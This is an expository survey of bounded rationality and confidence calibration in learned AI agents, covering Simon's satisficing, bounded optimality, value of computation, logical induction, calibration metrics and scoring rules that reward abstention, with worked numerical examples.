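# Bounded rationality and self-assessed uncertainty in learned AI agents

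## What it means for an agent to be limited, to doubt itself and to be calibrated

A learned agent is a system that learned how to choose actions or answers through training, rather than following rules a programmer wrote by hand. Examples include a program that became good at Go by playing against itself and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A large language model first learns to predict text, then goes through post-training, which makes it follow instructions and earn reward. Every learned agent has finite time, finite memory and incomplete knowledge. Researchers who study bounded rationality ask how an agent with those limits should choose, while those who study calibration ask whether the confidence an agent holds or states matches how often it is right.

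Bounded rationality and self-assessed uncertainty have separate histories, but they depend on each other in practice. An agent that misjudges its own uncertainty cannot tell when to think longer, check, ask or stop. If a language model assigns 95% confidence to a wrong sum, nothing prompts it to redo the sum.

### Having limits, using them well, knowing them

A chess program that must move after one second is limited, as every chess player is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* repeats the observation that working the game out exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Within its limit, the program can use its time well or badly. It might spend the whole second on one hopeless sacrifice, or divide it among the few moves that could decide the game. Even a program that searches very well may have no signal for which of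 its one-second choices are unreliable. Self-knowledge doesn't require skill either, since a weak player may know that he is weak.

The idea of using limits well goes back to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in his day assumed a chooser who knows every option and can compute every consequence. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) instead described a house seller who has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price and must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer above that price without working out the best possible sale. Simon came to call this satisficing, which means stopping at the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best. The standard rises when good offers come easily and falls when they don't. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*,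 Simon (1978) allowed that in the long run such moving standards might even amount to optimal choice once search costs are counted, but he cared more that the procedure works with a reasonable amount of calculation and very incomplete information.

An agent can be bounded, as the word is used here, without being defective. LessWrong's *Bounded Rationality*, a reference page on a forum about reasoning and AI, calls bounded rationality "a type of rationality, not a type of irrationality". But the economist Gary Becker called any departure from maximizing irrational, and Simon noted that his own bounded rationality counted as plain irrationality in Becker's terminology.

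Later theorists formalized the idea using three more terms. The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus the cost of the thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage that shows why the cost matters. A person has to bet on a remote digit of π, and strict probability theory requires them to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize is worth. Resource rationality means using limited computation to maximize expected benefit minus the cost of computing, so a resource-rational bettor would guess in that case. Bounded optimality applies to whole programs rather than single choices. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine does better in the same environment.

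### Four readings of confidence

No single number inside a learned agent is "its confidence". Researchers take readings from four places.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as a confidence. Confidence in a free-form answer is harder to measure. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, a study of GPT-3, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording. If a claim can be phrased in twenty ways, each phrasing may get a low probability even when the model makes the same claim every time it answers. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe one way around this, which is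 to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability it assigns to "true" relative to "false".

Stated confidence is a model's own report, in words or numbers, of how likely it is to be right, such as "I'm 70% sure". For many commercial systems, it is the only measure of confidence outsiders can get from a single answer, because the companies do not expose the token probabilities. It also applies to reasoning models, which are language models that have learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

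Measuring agreement among repeated answers doesn't require access to the model's internals either. The researcher asks the same question several times, relying on randomness in the model's sampling for variation, and sees how often the same answer returns. With free text, someone has to decide which answers count as the same. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew five answers per prompt, used a second model to group them by meaning, and computed semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread across the groups. The simplest version is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Five answers that all give 1912 in different words score 0, four for 1912 and one for 1915 score about 0.50, and five different years score about 1.61.

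Agreement across attempts shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is right, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cautions. A model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it. Some researchers combine agreement with stated confidence. The "self-consistency" score in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is the average confidence the model stated in the attempts that gave the most common answer.

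Agents that play games or control machines often make no statements. Many of them learn by reinforcement learning, that is, from rewards for the results of their actions. Many also compute a value estimate, which predicts the reward still to come from the present position. Simon already mentioned a chess valuation running from −1 to 1, though it was not learned. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1 and draws are impossible. An estimate of 0.8 then means a 90% chance of winning, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If draws are possible, the estimate no longer determines the chance of winning, because an estimate of 0 fits both a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing. A value estimate mixes how well things are going with how sure the agent is. For example, an agent that is certain it will lose has the lowest possible estimate, −1, but no doubt about the result.

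The readings can disagree because they measure different things: a choice of words, a report, a tendency to repeat, an expected reward. Even readings that should be closely related disagree widely. Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 openly available models on eight classification tasks. Question by question, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The correlation rose to 0.483 when they averaged over whole tasks first, but those averages are of little use in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

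Part of the reason is that models that have been through instruction training tend to report nearly the same high number for everything, and a number that hardly varies can't track much. Another part seems to lie in how the model produces the report. In experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), changing a model's internal activity just before it answered did not affect its stated confidence. The report appeared to come from a separate evaluation of the question and answer together, formed after the model had answered. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, activity just before the answer does predict both stated and token-based confidence, each partly independently of the other. The paper describes both as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. The two findings can both hold, since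 activity may predict a report without the model using that activity to produce it.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if its confidence at every level matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In symbols, Pr(right | confidence = p) = p for every p. Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy. An agent is underconfident if its average accuracy is higher than its average confidence.

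An agent that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If a second agent also gets 70 right but gives every answer 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence levels are still useless for finding the 30 wrong answers, because they are all the same. The second agent lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

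Three measures turn this into numbers.

- Expected calibration error, or ECE, comes from sorting answers into groups with similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps with larger groups counting for more.
- The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over answers, so lower is better.
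- AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

For the agent at 90% confidence, the squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each right answer and 0.9² = 0.81 for each wrong one. Its Brier score is the average of these errors, (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. The table also includes two more imaginary agents that each get 70 of 100 right.

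| Confidence the agent gives | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 60% on the 70 right answers, 50% on the 30 wrong ones | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The agent that gives 60% and 50% has by far the worst ECE, but a user who noticed the pattern could discard every answer scored 50% and keep only correct ones. Relabelling the scores would fix the agent's calibration without changing its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Relabelling cannot help the agent that gives 70% to everything, because its scores do not separate correct answers from wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that poor calibration leads a user to misread the score, while a score with zero discrimination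 carries no information.

The Brier score penalizes both failings, so a calibrated agent can still score above zero, as Lin and colleagues noted. An agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes.

Real systems fall between these simplified cases. Steyvers and Peters show that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was overconfident on multiple-choice questions even though its confidence separated right from wrong answers to a modest degree, with an AUROC of 0.778. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models without a reasoning stage on two sets of questions. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, while confidence stated on a scale of verbal labels reached only 0.53 to 0.65. The stated scores did better at predicting whether the model would later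 stand by its answer or abstain (decline to answer or act, or hand the decision to someone else). Stated confidence is therefore partly a measure of the model's readiness to commit, and readers who treat it as a plain estimate of correctness will sometimes be misled.

Comparisons between agents also need care. Discrimination depends partly on how good an agent is at the task, so a higher AUROC may reflect more skill at the questions rather than better self-knowledge, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* warns. A worse-calibrated agent may also state confidence that follows its token probabilities just as closely. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence had an ECE of 0.287 in instruction-trained models and 0.191 in base models, which have only learned to predict text, but it followed token probabilities at least as closely in the instruction-trained models.

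This may explain some of the contradictions in the literature about which reading of confidence to prefer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several: Tian and colleagues found stated scores better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement better than stated confidence. The paper itself finds that the ranking can change with how one measures it, even for the same answers.

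### Ignorance and chance

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from chance that more knowledge would not remove. Someone who has never heard of a town might give even odds that it lies north of the river. That uncertainty is epistemic, because a map would settle the question. The same person also gives even odds on a fair coin, but that uncertainty is aleatoric. A calibrated 50% looks the same in both cases, but it makes sense to look up the answer in the first and to accept the odds and act in the second.

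The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not firm. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that neither notion is absolute, because a change of setting can turn one into the other. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes a direct disagreement over a model too simple to fit the pattern in its data. Some researchers count the model's remaining error as aleatoric because more data will not reduce it, while others count it as epistemic because a better model would remove it.

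*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can remove and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove. It therefore objects to the common habit of defining ignorance as whatever more data would remove. For example, if the heating and the lights in a room always go on together, more readings from a sensor there will never show which of the two warms it, but a single reading with the heating on and the lights off will. This matters for a learned agent because more training on familiar situations may leave it just as ignorant about unfamiliar ones.

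In Savage's example of a bet on a digit of π, the bettor has all the information needed to work out the digit but hasn't done the computation. Limits on thinking are therefore a source of doubt separate from missing data, and an agent that uses its limited computation well has to weigh that doubt against the effort of removing it.

Evidence on how learned agents handle their limits and uncertainty comes from formal models of limited and self-doubting agents, experiments on how language models allocate computation, and tests of agents trained on one narrow goal. Researchers also compare the calibration of models with that of people, ask agents to forecast their own success, study the internal signals behind confidence and try to train them, and observe people who rely on the agents' answers.

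## Formal theories of a rational agent with limited computation

No chess program can solve the game exactly before its clock runs out. Under a theory that demands perfect play, every real program therefore fails equally, and the theory doesn't help an engineer choose between them. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian looked for a standard that a real machine could meet and compared four candidates.

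### Four standards of rationality

A perfectly rational agent maximizes expected utility at every instant, given what it has perceived so far (utility is a number for how good an outcome is). It doesn't have to know everything, but it must choose instantly. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started deliberating. A program that searches a chess game to the end meets this standard, though Russell and Subramanian remark that it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

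Metalevel rationality takes into account the time and computation that thinking uses. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of a computation and the action that the computation selects. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a similar idea, "type II" rationality, in 1971. However, choosing among computations is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem.

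Bounded optimality, the standard for whole programs, has an exact definition. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and E the environments it may face, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average utility of what happens when program l runs on M in those environments. The boundedly optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all l in L_M.

A perfectly rational agent maximizes the same quantity over every mapping from perceptions to actions, including those that no program could compute in time. Restricting the search to L_M makes the standard attainable by definition. The formula also needs no separate penalty for computation time, since a program that takes too long gets a lower V.

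A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Most don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results against a given population of grandmasters. Russell and Subramanian call such a program bounded optimal, but they admit that they can't say which one it is, and their definition doesn't provide a way to find it.

Judging programs instead of actions can change what counts as rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each do better by betraying the other, although both would gain if both cooperated. If players with unlimited computation know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is for both to betray in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that essentially cooperative play can be an equilibrium when the players are simple machines with limited memory.

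In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) list Simon's satisficing in place of metalevel rationality. They favor bounded optimality but grant that it is hard to achieve, and they report Shlomo Zilberstein's view that metareasoning (reasoning about how to allocate one's own reasoning) is the more promising practical route.

### A boundedly optimal mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian worked out boundedly optimal programs for one narrow class of machines. Their example is a machine that reads zip codes and sorts letters into bins. It can run several recognizers, which are neural networks with different running times. Each has a quality, defined as the expected reward for acting on its reading. The machine runs its recognizers in a fixed order, and when the next letter arrives, it sorts the current one using the answer from the highest-quality recognizer that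 has finished. The reward is 1 for the right bin, 0 for the wrong bin, and something in between for the reject bin, which gives the machine a simple way to abstain. Decision models of deferral treat this option more fully.

The best program depends on the time pressure. If the deadline is known in advance, the best program is the single highest-quality recognizer that can finish in time. If the value of an answer falls by a fixed amount c every second, it is the recognizer for which quality minus c times running time is highest. If the deadline is random, a sequence of recognizers can be better than any single one, because a quick recognizer can provide a rough answer before an early deadline.

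Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the interruption is equally likely at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one yields nothing if the interruption comes in the first 2 seconds, 0.2 if it comes between 2 and 7 seconds, and 0.5 after that. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 7-second procedure gives the best answers, but running it alone has an expected value of only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 5-second procedure alone gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so with only three procedures to choose from, the sequence does no better than the best single procedure.

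With more recognizers, the best sequence outperforms the best single network. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with 40 networks, using an assumed formula for how accuracy rises with running time. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at around six letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7% better on the same hardware. The sequence's performance hardly changed when arrivals became more irregular, while the best single network fell behind.

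The calculation assumes that the designer knows how good each recognizer is. In practice someone has to estimate this from experience, and Russell and Subramanian proved a limit on how much the errors can reduce performance. Suppose each learned recognizer is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth. With high probability, the resulting program falls short of the boundedly optimal one by at most ε + 2ε_q. Errors about the machine's own accuracy count twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence and also underrate a better one. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.05, the limit is 0.12, of which 0.10 comes from misjudged accuracy.

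A slightly faster chip may change which program is strictly bounded optimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors, as computer scientists do when comparing algorithms. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is some constant k such that the program, on a machine k times as fast, does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine, for all environments beyond some level of complexity.

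A single program can have this property under every kind of time pressure. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the three procedures above, it runs nothing, then the 2-second procedure twice, then the 7-second one. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. The fourfold speed makes up for the time spent on shorter attempts and for deadlines that fall between two budgets. The program still needs a signal that time is up, or a standard of quality at which to stop.

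### The value of a computation

Russell and Eric Wefald, in work published in 1989 and 1991, studied agents that, unlike the mail sorter, decide whether a particular case deserves more thought. They treated a computation as an action that takes time and helps only if it leads the agent to a better choice.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A is worth 5. Option B is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4. Without further thought, the agent should take A and get 5. If it first works out what B is worth, it takes B in the 40% of cases where B is worth 10 and A in the rest, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Thinking first raises the expected result by 2, so it is worthwhile if the time and computation it uses are worth less than 2.

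A different agent is sure that B is worth exactly 4. Its average estimate of B is the same, and it also chooses A, but it sees no gain from checking and never does. What it lacks is doubt. The probability that an agent gives to B being worth 10 determines what it will pay to find out:

| Probability given to B being worth 10 | Choice without checking | Expected gain from checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | 0.25 |
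| 0.4 | A | 2 |
| 0.5 | either | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | B | 0.5 |
| 1 | B | 0 |

Suppose the true probability is 0.4 and checking reduces the agent's payoff by 1. An agent that checks gets 6 on average. An agent that believes the probability is 0.05 declines to check and gets 5, while one that believes it is 0.9 takes B unchecked and averages 4. Too much doubt can also reduce the payoff. If B is certainly worth 4 but the agent treats it as a gamble, it loses 1 by confirming a choice it would have made anyway. An agent can follow the rule for valuing computation perfectly and still run useless checks or skip useful ones, because the rule takes the agent's uncertainty as given.

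Most checks are also fallible. If the check gives the right verdict 80% of the time, the gain falls from 2 to 1. At 60% the gain is zero, because a favorable verdict raises the probability that B is worth 10 only to 0.5, which makes the two options equal. But two independent 60% checks are together worth 0.24, because two favorable verdicts raise the probability to 0.6 and make B worth 6. An agent that values its computations one at a time would run neither check. This illustrates why metalevel rationality is difficult. The agent may have to evaluate whole sequences of computations before it can tell whether the first is worthwhile.

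### Doubt about facts one could compute

To value a computation, an agent needs probabilities for its possible results. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical results, because it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from what the agent already accepts. It therefore treats the remote digit of π in Savage's bet as certain.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for such probabilities that a computer program can meet. They imagined a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement proves true. Each day the program sets prices between 0 and 1 for some of the statements, and these prices serve as its probabilities. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings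 grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a program whose prices no such trader can exploit, and the paper proves that one exists by constructing it.

Because the condition rules out easy profits, it leads to a form of calibration, as the digits of π illustrate. Suppose the program prices a long series of statements of the form "this remote digit is a 7" at 0.3, and one in ten turns out to be true. A trader that sells a share in each collects 0.3 and pays out 0.1 on average, a profit of 0.2 a share for as long as the mispricing lasts. The price must therefore settle near 0.1, unless some quick method predicts the digits better than chance. If such a method exists, some trader uses it, and the program has to learn to give high prices to the true statements it picks out, even before anyone has proved them.

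The guarantees of logical induction hold in the long run but put no useful limit on how wrong a probability may be at a particular step. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed is also far too slow to use. Logical induction describes reasonable uncertainty about unfinished reasoning, but an agent would need something like the value of computation to choose its next computation based on that uncertainty.

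### Effort as a cost, in minds and in policies

Psychologists have applied the same accounting to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental strategy, or heuristic, for a given situation as

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }, taken over all heuristics h that the brain can carry out.

The cost covers the time the heuristic takes and the mental resources it uses, valued by what they could have achieved elsewhere. A researcher first states the problem that a mental capacity solves. The researcher then assumes a set of basic operations and their costs, and derives the algorithm that makes the best trade-off. Finally, the researcher compares the algorithm's predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions where the predictions are wrong.

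In one much-studied task, people watch moving dots and judge whether more of them go left or right, taking as long as they like and earning a reward for right answers. A standard model adds up the evidence for one side minus the evidence for the other and answers when the total reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes answers slower but more accurate. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues derived the threshold that earns the most reward per second, and people gather more evidence than it requires before they answer. Deriving the optimal strategy can therefore reveal people's errors as well as justify behavior that looks like error. It can also justify a shortcut. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing with an adjustable standard is the optimal strategy for certain problems in which information is costly.

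In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, development and lifelong learning have already mostly solved the equation, and a person applies the resulting rule without solving the equation in their head. Since those processes have limited experience, they also give a version in which the heuristic only has to be the best given what experience has revealed about the environment.

In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Isaac Davis objects that modelers often work out the ideal solution for an unlimited mind and then look for the best approximation that takes little computation. For many common problems, even approximating the ideal to a fixed accuracy takes too long in general, and some crude rules outperform an approximation of the ideal that uses the same resources. Davis wants researchers to optimize an agent's representation of uncertainty together with the procedure that operates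 on it. He adds that proving that a behavior is a good use of resources can justify the behavior without explaining how anyone came by it.

Another branch of the theory measures effort in bits. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys work that treats a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, as a communication channel from situations to actions. The agent maximizes its expected reward subject to a limit R on the mutual information between situation and action, which is the number of bits the action carries about the situation.

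Consider four equally likely situations, each with its own correct action out of four. An agent needs 2 bits of information about the situation to be always right, and with none it is right a quarter of the time. With about 1 bit, it can be right 81% of the time by choosing actions at random, with errors spread evenly over the three wrong actions. An agent that uses its 1 bit only to tell one pair of situations from the other is right half the time.

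A designer can also penalize the use of information instead of capping it. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, among others, developed a version in which the agent starts from a default policy π₀ and chooses a policy π to maximize expected utility minus (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π₀), measures how far the agent's choice probabilities depart from the default, and a larger β reduces the penalty for departing. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) × e^(βU(a)), where U(a) is the action's utility. If two actions have utilities 1 and 0 and the default is an even split, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5. As β approaches 0, its choice probabilities approach the default. This penalty is closely related to the cap on information, because mutual information is the average divergence of the agent's choice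 probabilities from its own overall mix of actions.

Bits measure effort imperfectly. An agent could compute for an hour and then answer yes or no, and its effort would count as at most 1 bit. Lieder and Griffiths make a similar point in reply to a proposal to express every mental limit as a channel capacity. They say that some limits are on how much computation one can do on a representation, whatever its size.

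Identifying an environment exactly may take far more bits than an agent can ever collect, so Arumugam and colleagues describe agents that aim to learn a simplified model instead. If D is the tolerated squared error in the value of any action, the loss from never learning the finer details is at most 2(H + 1)√D per episode, where H is the number of steps. With 10 steps, each worth at most 1, and D = 0.0001, the agent loses at most 0.22 out of a possible 10. But it needs less information from the environment, which reduces the loss from exploring. The agent chooses how much error to tolerate before it decides what to learn, and its uncertainty about the environment guides its exploration.

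### Who makes the trade-off

These theories all involve a trade-off between results and effort. In a learned agent, the designer can set this trade-off by choosing the size of a network or the number of steps it runs. Training can set it by rewarding answers that are good and take little computation. The agent can also set it while running, by judging whether a problem deserves more work.

Suppose a sorter can use either of two recognizers. One has quality 0.6 and takes 1 second, and the other has quality 0.9 and takes 5 seconds. If each second carries a penalty of 0.1, the faster recognizer is better, with a net score of 0.5 against 0.4. A designer who knows the penalty installs the faster one. Training with that penalty could produce a network that always stops after 1 second. An agent that compares the two recognizers on each run also picks the faster one. As long as nothing changes, all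 three sorters behave identically and may be boundedly optimal.

When the penalty for time drops to 0.02 per second, the slow recognizer is worth 0.8 and the quick one 0.58. Only the agent that makes the comparison itself will switch to the slow one. The other two sorters will keep using the quick one, because the designer or the training process fixed that choice beforehand. The agent itself is economizing if it adjusts its effort during the run to the stakes, the time penalty and its uncertainty about the current case. Only then can its confidence in its current answer affect how hard it works.

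Training and run-time choice can together determine how much an agent computes. If the penalty for computation time varies during training and the agent can observe it, training may instill a rule to compute longer when the penalty is low. Training supplies the rule, but the agent applies it to the present case and will adjust its effort when the penalty changes. Experiments that vary the problem and the budget could test whether reasoning models have such a rule or merely a habit of writing at length.

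The mail sorter is at the other extreme. An algorithm outside the machine arranges the recognizers, and in the version with learning, the learning also happens outside the machine. Russell and Subramanian note that an agent that learns as it runs may have no stable best program. An agent too small for a stable best program has to keep rewriting itself as its old program goes out of date.

### Two objections

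Deciding whether to think takes computation, and so does deciding whether to make that decision, so an agent that had to justify every step would never act. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus raised a version of this problem in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. They argued that a serious theory of bounded rationality must assume that people trade effort against quality optimally, which contradicts common sense. Lieder and Griffiths answered that nobody could meet this demand, because finding the best trade-off every time is even harder than finding the best decision. A resource-rational agent decides when to think using a rule that takes little computation. The rule only has to do well on average, so the agent will sometimes think too little and sometimes too much.

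Bounded optimality ends the regress in the same way. Every program has some bottom level that it simply executes, and V already accounts for the computation that level uses. This solves the problem for the agent, but the designer or the training process must still search for the program. That search can be hard even for simple sequences of recognizers. Russell and Subramanian report a result by John Binder that an algorithm may need exponentially many queries if it can learn about the deadlines only by querying their distribution. However, the search is done once instead of at every decision, and a good but imperfect program is still useful.

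The other objection is that a theorist who can assume any limit can make any behavior optimal. In the extreme case, a machine can run only one program, so that program is boundedly optimal for it, however badly it performs. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. If an agent in the earlier example always takes A without checking, a theorist can say that checking would lower its payoff by more than 2. If it always takes B, the theorist can say that it values B for some hidden reason. Ma and Woodford, in another of the published commentaries, complained that modelers have no principled way to choose which limits to assume, and that the limits vary widely across existing models.

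Lieder and Griffiths concede that a successful model can't prove that people are resource-rational, and they present the assumption of optimality as a way to generate hypotheses. Their defense is that researchers must ground a proposed limit in evidence or test it. In the example, someone who claims that checking costs more than 2 should be able to lower the cost and see the agent begin to check at the predicted point, whereas someone who adjusts the cost after every observation predicts nothing.

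The objection is somewhat weaker for artificial agents, because an engineer can count operations, assign them a penalty and run the same agent again under a different limit. People can still disagree about what the agent is maximizing. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe that language models can look irrational because researchers judge them by measures other than the goals of their training. A model that writes thousands of words to solve an easy sum may be wasting effort by the user's standard, but not by the standard of a training process that didn't penalize length.

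### Measuring rationality in reinforcement-learning agents

*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) proposes a measure of rationality that does not account for the computation an agent uses. It compares each action the agent takes with the best one available. The loss at a step is Q\*(s, a°) − Q\*(s, a), where Q\* is the total reward to expect from taking an action in situation s and acting optimally afterwards, a° is the best action, and a is the action taken. The paper adds up the losses over an episode and compares the total in deployment with the average total in training.

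The difference has two sources. The first is the change of environment. Qian and colleagues prove an upper bound on its effect that grows with the distance between the two environments and with the square of the episode's length. The second is imperfect generalization from finite experience. More training episodes shrink only part of the upper bound on this second effect, so even unlimited training doesn't guarantee that the difference disappears.

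Qian and colleagues tested the theory on two small standard tasks: carrying passengers around a grid in a taxi and walking along a cliff edge. The environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one during training, but never in deployment. More frequent replacements in training made the difference larger. At best, a penalty on large network weights reduced the difference from 35.3 to 15.1 in the taxi task and from 206.7 to 150.1 in the cliff task. They report full agreement with their hypotheses, but two of the five penalty strengths left the cliff result almost unchanged, and the taxi figure of 35.3 has a standard deviation of 22.9 over five runs.

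The measure helps to separate an agent that never learned to act well from one whose training no longer fits its surroundings. Qian and colleagues call an agent boundedly rational if it doesn't always take the best action, so the measure doesn't show how well an agent uses limited computation. The best possible program for a tiny chip can have a large loss, while an agent that uses unlimited computation to find the same moves slightly more reliably has a smaller one.

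When Q\* is unknown, as it is for most real tasks, Qian and colleagues substitute the learning algorithm's estimate. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest then has a measured loss of zero, even if its ratings are badly wrong. Their theorem allows for this by adding 2Hε to the possible error, where ε is the largest error in the estimated values and H is again the number of steps. Finding ε requires information beyond the agent's own ratings.

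## Decision models of when doubt pays

An agent's confidence ratings may mislead it, but whoever sets its rewards and penalties can make admitting doubt worthwhile. The calculation is simple for each choice an uncertain agent faces: what probability to state, whether to answer, and whether to hand the decision to a person.

### Why the Brier score rewards an honest report

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the agent states a confidence of q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

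L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

This expands to p − 2pq + q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on the agent's report. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the agent does best by reporting p.

If p = 0.7, stating 90% or 50% instead of 70% adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected loss. Small exaggerations add little. For example, stating 75% adds only 0.05² = 0.0025.

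Statisticians call a score proper if honest reporting gives the best expected result, as it does with the Brier score. The plain distance between the report q and the outcome is not proper. Its expected loss is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. When p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.42, while claiming certainty lowers it to 0.30.

A proper score rewards an agent for reporting what it believes, but only learning from results can correct a wrong belief. The Brier score is also a poor goal on its own for an agent that picks its answers. The term p(1 − p) is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1, so an agent could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect score. Training with calibration rewards must therefore also reward correct answers.

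### When silence is better than an answer

Often an agent has to choose between answering and keeping silent. Suppose a right answer earns 1, silence earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a number the examiner picks between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p exceeds t. If the examiner wants answers only from an agent that is more than 75% sure, the penalty must be 0.75/0.25 = 3. The table gives the expected score for answering under four penalties.

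| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering at p = 0.6 | Answering at p = 0.8 | Answering at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always has a higher expected score than not answering. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is small but still above zero, the score for not answering.

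Calibration and discrimination both affect how well an agent does under this rule. The four imaginary agents described earlier, each of which gets 70 of 100 answers right, illustrate this when the penalty is 3. The agent that gives 90% confidence to everything answers every question and scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20, which is worse than answering nothing. The agent that gives 70% to everything is perfectly calibrated, but it answers nothing and scores 0. The agent that gives 60% to its right answers and 50% to its wrong ones also scores 0, although relabeling its confidence levels could raise its score to 70. The agent that gives 90% to half its answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% to the rest does best. It answers only the first half and scores 45 − 3 × 5 = 30.

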